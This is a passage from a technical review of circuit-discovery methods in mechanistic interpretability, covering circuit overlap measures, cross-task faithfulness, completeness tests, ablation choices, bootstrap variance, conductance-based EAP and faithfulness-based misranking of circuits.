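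Overlap also depends on which parts of the circuits one compares and how one breaks ties. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict steps in short proofs. They compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of a model that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. The ten most important heads overlapped strongly when they used a fixed rule to break ties between heads with equal scores, but much less when they broke ties at random. Groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than by chance.

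*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows how low overlap between circuits can wrongly suggest that their mechanisms differ. The researchers had models copy a sequence of tokens and extracted separate circuits for groups of rarer and more common tokens. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with only one group also helped with the others. In four of five models, the edges shared by most groups gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The researchers recommend running each circuit on every condition before concluding that the mechanisms differ, a test similar to cross-task faithfulness.

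### Repairing the overlap score

An obvious fix for the Hypernymy case is to measure overlap by recall, the share of one circuit's nodes that another circuit contains. Suppose one circuit has 100 nodes and another has 58, all of which are also in the larger one. Their Jaccard index is 0.58 in either direction, but the larger circuit contains 100% of the smaller, while the smaller contains only 58% of the larger. This asymmetry might explain why a large circuit does well on a smaller circuit's task while the smaller circuit fails on the larger one's.

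Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov tried recall for both nodes and edges. It reflected the similarity of the Greater-Than variants and the wide reach of the Hypernymy circuit, but it also introduced new errors, such as overstating how similar Hypernymy is to the Greater-Than tasks. They don't rule out that another asymmetric measure would work.

Their other proposal is to weight each edge by its importance, for example in a weighted graph edit distance, which measures how much one would have to change one graph to get the other. Researchers would then have to publish edge scores along with their circuits. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) uses a related measure to compare circuits for different reasoning patterns. If $w_i(e)$ and $w_j(e)$ are the scores of edge $e$ in the two circuits, the weighted overlap is

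$$\frac{\sum_e \min\{w_i(e), w_j(e)\}}{\sum_e \max\{w_i(e), w_j(e)\}}.$$

Suppose a circuit has one edge with a score of 10 and 99 edges with a score of 0.1 each, and a second circuit lacks only the important edge. The ordinary overlap is 0.99, but the weighted overlap is 9.9/19.9, or about 0.50. The weighted figure is a much better warning, though it still doesn't predict that the second circuit will fail completely. Weighted overlap also depends on accurate scores. On SVA, EAP scores the edge into MLP 0 too low, so weighting both circuits by EAP scores would give too little weight to the edge that matters.

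Hanna and colleagues used both kinds of measure again in a follow-up, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). It tests whether formal tasks, which test knowledge of language itself, such as grammar, use different circuits from functional tasks, which put language to use. Measured by overlap, the formal tasks did not form a consistent group, and the formal and functional circuits shared little, mostly MLPs. Measured by cross-task faithfulness, the formal circuits were more similar to one another than to the functional circuits. Circuit size again influenced the result somewhat.

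### From transfer to a shared mechanism

Cross-task faithfulness rests on the assumption that if a model solves two tasks with the same mechanism, the circuit for each should work on the other. But a circuit can work on both tasks without capturing a shared mechanism, as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*.

They used EAP-IG to find one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for addition and one for entity binding. In the entity binding task, the prompt places objects in lettered boxes and the model has to name the object in one of them. They found a third circuit using a dataset with equal numbers of prompts from each task. Each circuit has 5% of the model's edges.

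| Data used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, yet the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. It mostly combines the two. Of its edges, 28% are in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

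This doesn't happen with every method. With EAP, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, although seven of the nine task pairs tested with EAP did show the effect. The circuits are also large by the standard of *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, which aimed for 1–2% of the edges, and a smaller circuit would have less room for two mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues then tested whether a single task can involve several mechanisms. They wrote variants of four tasks, such as IOI with three people instead of two, or entity binding with the queried object at different positions in a list. They found a circuit for each variant and compared 136 pairs of circuits across three models. They counted a circuit as transferring if it did as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit, allowing for sampling noise. Both circuits transferred in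 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

These pairs provide many more cases of moderate overlap than the nine-task experiment, and edge overlap hardly distinguished the outcomes. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and a lower 0.45 for the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction. Two circuits found from separate halves of the data for a single variant had an overlap of 0.58, so a typical one-way pair overlaps almost as much as two circuits found for the same variant.

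Two circuits with low overlap can transfer to each other's tasks better than two with higher overlap. The circuits for adding two and three numbers in Llama have an overlap of only 0.36, but each does as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the entity-binding circuits for the third and eighth positions have an overlap of 0.46, but neither transfers. On prompts about the eighth position, the third-position circuit has a faithfulness of 0.39, compared with 0.93 for the eighth-position circuit.

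In the other direction, the eighth-position circuit still scores 0.96 on the third position, but this counts as a failure because that position's own circuit scores 1.08. Any loss larger than the noise counts as a failure, so many circuits that failed to transfer may still be faithful enough for most purposes. Overlap can also be informative. Across the eight positions in Qwen, it falls from 0.60–0.76 between neighbouring positions to 0.41 between the first and the last, and transfer weakens as it falls.

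Transfer in only one direction is also ambiguous, because one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or the two may be different mechanisms that share some parts. Even transfer in both directions is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism if the prompts for each variant involve several mechanisms, since each circuit could then be a mixture of them.

To look for such mixtures, Rai and colleagues compute EAP-IG scores for each prompt separately, cluster prompts that rely on similar edges, and then find one circuit per cluster. For the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, the clusters largely separated the two variants. In four of the seven, circuits from different clusters were clearly faithful to different variants, while random groups of prompts showed a boundary between the variants in two. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping,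 and Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses to test.

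## What a high faithfulness score does and does not show

A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still mix several mechanisms, as Rai and colleagues showed. It can also lack parts that matter. Suppose the helpful heads for a task raise the logit difference by 4 in total and one opposing head lowers it by 1, so the full model's logit difference is 3. A circuit that leaves out the opposing head and a helpful head worth 1 also has a logit difference of 3. If the corrupted baseline is 0, the circuit's faithfulness is exactly 1, even though two components are missing.

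Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov acknowledge in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that many different circuits can reach the same faithfulness, but they expect a circuit that is also complete, with no helpful or opposing components missing, to be nearly unique. They select edges by absolute score to make their circuits complete, but this doesn't help them find backup heads. Patching a backup head on its own changes little while the main heads are working, so it tends to get a low score.

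Wang and colleagues tested completeness by removing the same components from the circuit and from the model. If nothing is missing, the two should go on behaving alike whatever one removes. Formally,

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit, where $F$ is performance on the task, $C$ the circuit and $M$ the full model. Niels and Iván, who analysed this test in a post on the forum LessWrong, give an example with a backup. Node A does half of a task and node B₁ does the other half. Node B₂ could also do that second half, but B₁ suppresses it. The circuit made of A and B₁ performs perfectly. If one removes B₁, the circuit's score falls to a half, while the full model switches to B₂ and performs as well as before. The gap reveals the missing backup.

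Nobody can run this test in full, because a circuit of 26 heads has 67 million subsets and one of 300 edges has about $10^{90}$. Wang and colleagues instead tested random subsets and whole classes of heads, and searched greedily for the subset with the largest gap. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov object that this takes a lot of computation and that it is unclear which random ablations are sensible.

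A large gap doesn't always mean something is missing, either. In another example from Niels and Iván, node A does the whole task, and two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel out. With zero ablation, A alone is a perfect circuit, and so are all three nodes together. A circuit with A and only the +1 node fails the completeness test, but removing the +1 node fixes it.

Overlap might still be useful for measuring completeness. If a hand-found circuit were complete, we could measure a new circuit by the share of the hand-found one it contains. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov consider this, but they don't trust hand-found circuits enough and would prefer a measure that doesn't need a reference circuit. They have not shown that EAP-IG's circuits are complete.

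### The score depends on the ablation

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov use corrupted signals, but they expect the averages over many prompts that other researchers use to "yield similar results". Miller, Chughtai and Saunders tested choices like this one on the IOI circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*.

Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87% by replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages, treating each token position separately. When Miller, Chughtai and Saunders ablated edges instead of heads, the median score rose well above 100%. This is a problem because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as edges at particular positions, so the edge test fits their hypothesis best. Ignoring positions lowered the score, and some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher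 scores than dividing the circuit's average by the model's.

Corrupted signals gave lower scores than averages did. The difference was statistically significant for heads but not for edges, so Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov's expectation is not clearly wrong for the kind of test they use. However, this result comes from a single circuit, and a difference that fails a significance test may still be real.

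In a trained model nobody knows the right circuit, so Miller, Chughtai and Saunders also studied tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had written from a short program. One of these models outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads receives an edge from the input but uses only the position of each token from that edge. Positions are the same in every prompt, so patching in signals from another prompt leaves this information intact, and the edge can be left out of the circuit. Replacing the signal with zeros destroys the information, so the circuit has to include the edge.

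Conmy and colleagues had compared the output of three search algorithms with the zero-ablation circuit, and the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. But these algorithms use patching or approximate it, and when their output was compared with the circuit that matches patching, all three had recovered it perfectly.

To stay faithful under zero ablation, an IOI circuit has to include whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all. Under patching from the "Alice" prompt, it doesn't, because the patched activations already supply that. Both ablations are valid, but they test different things, so they can give the same circuit very different scores. A score of 0.87 is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says which activations were used on the edges outside the circuit.

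The score also varies between prompts. For the IOI circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders infer that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher offer a more benign explanation of the outliers. Faithfulness is the change in the circuit's metric between the corrupted and the clean prompt, divided by the change in the model's, and on some prompts the model's metric barely changes. If it changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the faithfulness is 21, although the two differ by only 0.2. The extreme scores tended to occur on prompts where the model's metric changed little, and on those prompts the difference between circuit and model was usually small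 too.

Division is only part of the explanation. On prompts where the model reacts weakly, its most important edges contribute much less than usual, but the minor edges contribute nearly the same amount, so the edges outside the circuit account for a larger share of the effect. This explains the outliers, but it less clearly explains the wide spread among ordinary prompts.

### Different data, different circuits

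A circuit found on one set of prompts is an estimate, and another set might have given a different circuit. Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much EAP-IG's circuits vary in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion parameters each. They used the bootstrap, which creates new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed. They ran EAP-IG on each new dataset and compared the circuits in pairs.

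The average Jaccard index was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 edges with that overlap have about 72 edges in common. The average hides large differences between models, as these results for GPT-2 small and the base version of Llama show:

| Model and task | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 11% |
| GPT-2 small, SVA | 1.00 | 8% |
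| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 66% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SVA | 0.66 | 80% |

The Llama circuits for IOI and SVA usually give a different answer from the full model, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits with a high faithfulness score. Méloux and colleagues enlarged each circuit only until it had a path from input to output, without requiring it to be faithful. The circuits they report for the chat version of Llama have between 3 and 33 edges. In the more relevant GPT-2 results, EAP-IG found the same SVA circuit every time, while the IOI circuits varied moderately.

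Circuits were more consistent across newly generated datasets, with an average overlap of 0.790, than across bootstrap samples. This is odd, since the bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new data. The two tests may have differed in some other way, such as the size or source of the datasets.

The circuit found also depends on the method's settings. On Greater-Than in the chat model, two configurations gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that disagreed with the model on 20% and 19% of prompts, respectively, but shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086). On IOI, the lowest overlap was 0.071, or one shared edge, but those circuits were wrong on most prompts. Changing only the ablation, from corrupted signals to averages, gave an overlap of 0.57 on Greater-Than and 0.96 on SVA. Whether the two ablations "yield similar results" seems to depend on the task.

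When Méloux and colleagues varied all the settings together on Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, they got 330 circuits, but together these used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. One edge, from MLP 10 to the output, was in 91.5% of the circuits. Some of the variation between circuits would remain even with a perfect method. On IOI, the exact effect of ablating an edge differs a lot from prompt to prompt, although EAP's estimates fluctuate even more relative to their size.

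Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average overlap between circuits across bootstrap samples, along with how much the circuits' error varies. Adding a lot of noise to the interventions made the circuits more alike but much less accurate, so stability doesn't guarantee quality. Finding different circuits in different samples also doesn't prove that a model has several equally good ones, because edges with scores close to the cut-off can enter or leave the circuit when the data change.

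### A steadier way to score edges

Part of the instability comes from how EAP-IG uses its gradients. It multiplies their average by the total change in the signal, which treats the signal as if it moved by the same amount at every step. Wu, Tonin and Cevher propose conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which multiplies each gradient by how far the signal actually moved at that step. If $x^0,\dots,x^K$ are the blended inputs, $a^k$ is one component of an edge's signal at step $k$, and $M$ is the task metric, the two scores are

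$$\text{EAP-IG:}\;\; \frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}
\qquad
\text{CEAP:}\;\; \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\bigl(a^{k+1}-a^k\bigr).$$

If the signal in the earlier toy metric $\min(a,1)$ goes from 0 to 2 and reaches 1 after a tenth of the path, the slope is 1 for that tenth and 0 afterwards. The average slope is 0.1, which EAP-IG multiplies by the total change of 2 to give the edge a score of 0.2. CEAP multiplies the slope of 1 by the change of 1 that occurred while that slope applied, which gives a score of 1, the true effect.

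Now add a second edge with a true effect of 0.5, whose signal moves evenly and affects the metric linearly. Both methods score it correctly, so EAP-IG ranks the less important edge first and CEAP does not. Wu, Tonin and Cevher prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always gives a higher absolute score to the branch whose corruption changes the output more, while integrated gradients may not. The proof doesn't guarantee the right ranking in a transformer, because later layers combine their inputs in ways other than addition.

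The experiments compared CEAP and EAP-IG on SVA, IOI and Greater-Than in four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using circuits found from four separate samples of 1,000 prompts. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, but their faithfulness was only comparable. Both methods used 200 steps, so it is unclear how much of CEAP's gain would remain with five steps, the setting at which EAP-IG needs little compute.

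CEAP doesn't help when the wording of the prompts changes. The two studies of variance can seem to contradict each other on how much rewording changes circuits. Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing changed circuits relatively little, with an average overlap of 0.799, but Wu, Tonin and Cevher found two groups of SVA prompts in GPT-2 small whose circuits had almost no edges in common.

But the two studies measured different things. Méloux and colleagues paraphrased the prompts in a dataset and found one circuit for the whole dataset. They did not paraphrase the SVA prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a circuit for each prompt and compared prompts built from different sentence templates. Some of these templates differ by more than a paraphrase. The verb after "The keys from the cabinets" has to agree with the first noun, "keys", while the verb after "The keys that the man" has to agree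 with the last noun, "man".

A circuit averaged over many templates can be stable even if the model handles each template differently. Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that finding one circuit for a whole task may be impossible, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. In one case, they used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another prompt, but the model shifted towards singular verbs instead.

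### Choosing between two circuits

An imperfect score might still be good enough for choosing the better of two circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on four tasks whose circuits had already been found by hand: IOI, Greater-Than, completing Python documentation, and predicting acronyms. They ran each of four methods 30 times per task: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC, and Edge-SP, which trains a mask over the edges. They made every circuit the same size as the hand-found one for its task.

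They then scored each circuit on faithfulness and behaviour, in both cases replacing the signals outside the circuit with signals from other prompts. Faithfulness was the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's on 100 prompts, with lower divergence counting as more faithful. Behaviour was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on another 100 prompts or, for Greater-Than, how often it gave a valid year. They counted a pair of circuits from the same method as misranked if the more faithful one did worse on behaviour.

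| Method | Misranked pairs | Average loss in misranked pairs (percentage points) | Average agreement with the model on IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 90.5% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 98.1% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 94.7% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 85.6% |

A misranking usually makes little difference. With EAP-IG, choosing the more faithful circuit of a misranked pair loses about one answer in a hundred. EAP-IG probably has the highest misranking rate because its circuits are so similar in quality that small differences between two sets of 100 prompts can easily reverse their order. The IOI figures also support Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov's original claim that EAP-IG finds better circuits than EAP.

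Part of the disagreement may come from the measures themselves. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 55% and "John" 45%. One circuit gives them 48% and 52%, and another gives them 90% and 10%. Only the second circuit gives the right answer, but its KL divergence from the model is 0.41, compared with 0.01 for the first. Geng and colleagues would count this as a misranking, yet the first circuit is arguably the better description of the model. They acknowledge that the two measures need not agree, and found similar misranking rates with scores based on logit and probability differences.

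The behavioural test also uses ablation, so it isn't a neutral check on faithfulness scores. When Geng and colleagues computed faithfulness with averages instead of signals from other prompts, the misranking rate for EAP-IG rose from 24.4% to 46.2%. They kept the behavioural test unchanged, so the two measures used different ablations. This is further evidence that the choice between averages and patching matters, at least for telling similar circuits apart.

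Zero ablation led to much more serious mistakes in a separate experiment on variants of the hand-found circuits, made by swapping components in and out. On Greater-Than, it misranked 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. With signals from other prompts, the figures were 4.4% and 1.2 points. Some mistakes with those signals were still serious, and 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs across the four tasks lost at least five points.

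Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the altered inputs that a circuit receives during the test. To check this, they took 100 pairs that stayed misranked on new prompts and restored the model's own signals on some of the edges outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of edges that, when restored, gave the behaviourally better circuit the higher faithfulness score on both the original and the new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of edges was enough.

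The figure of 96 is less decisive than it sounds, because Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 random sets of edges for each pair. With only two possible rankings, some reversals would probably have happened by chance. Checking each reversal on new prompts reduces that risk but does not remove it. The restored signals may also give a circuit information that it could not have computed itself. Geng and colleagues therefore present restoration as a way to diagnose the problem, not as a better score, and they leave open how to isolate a circuit without distorting its inputs.
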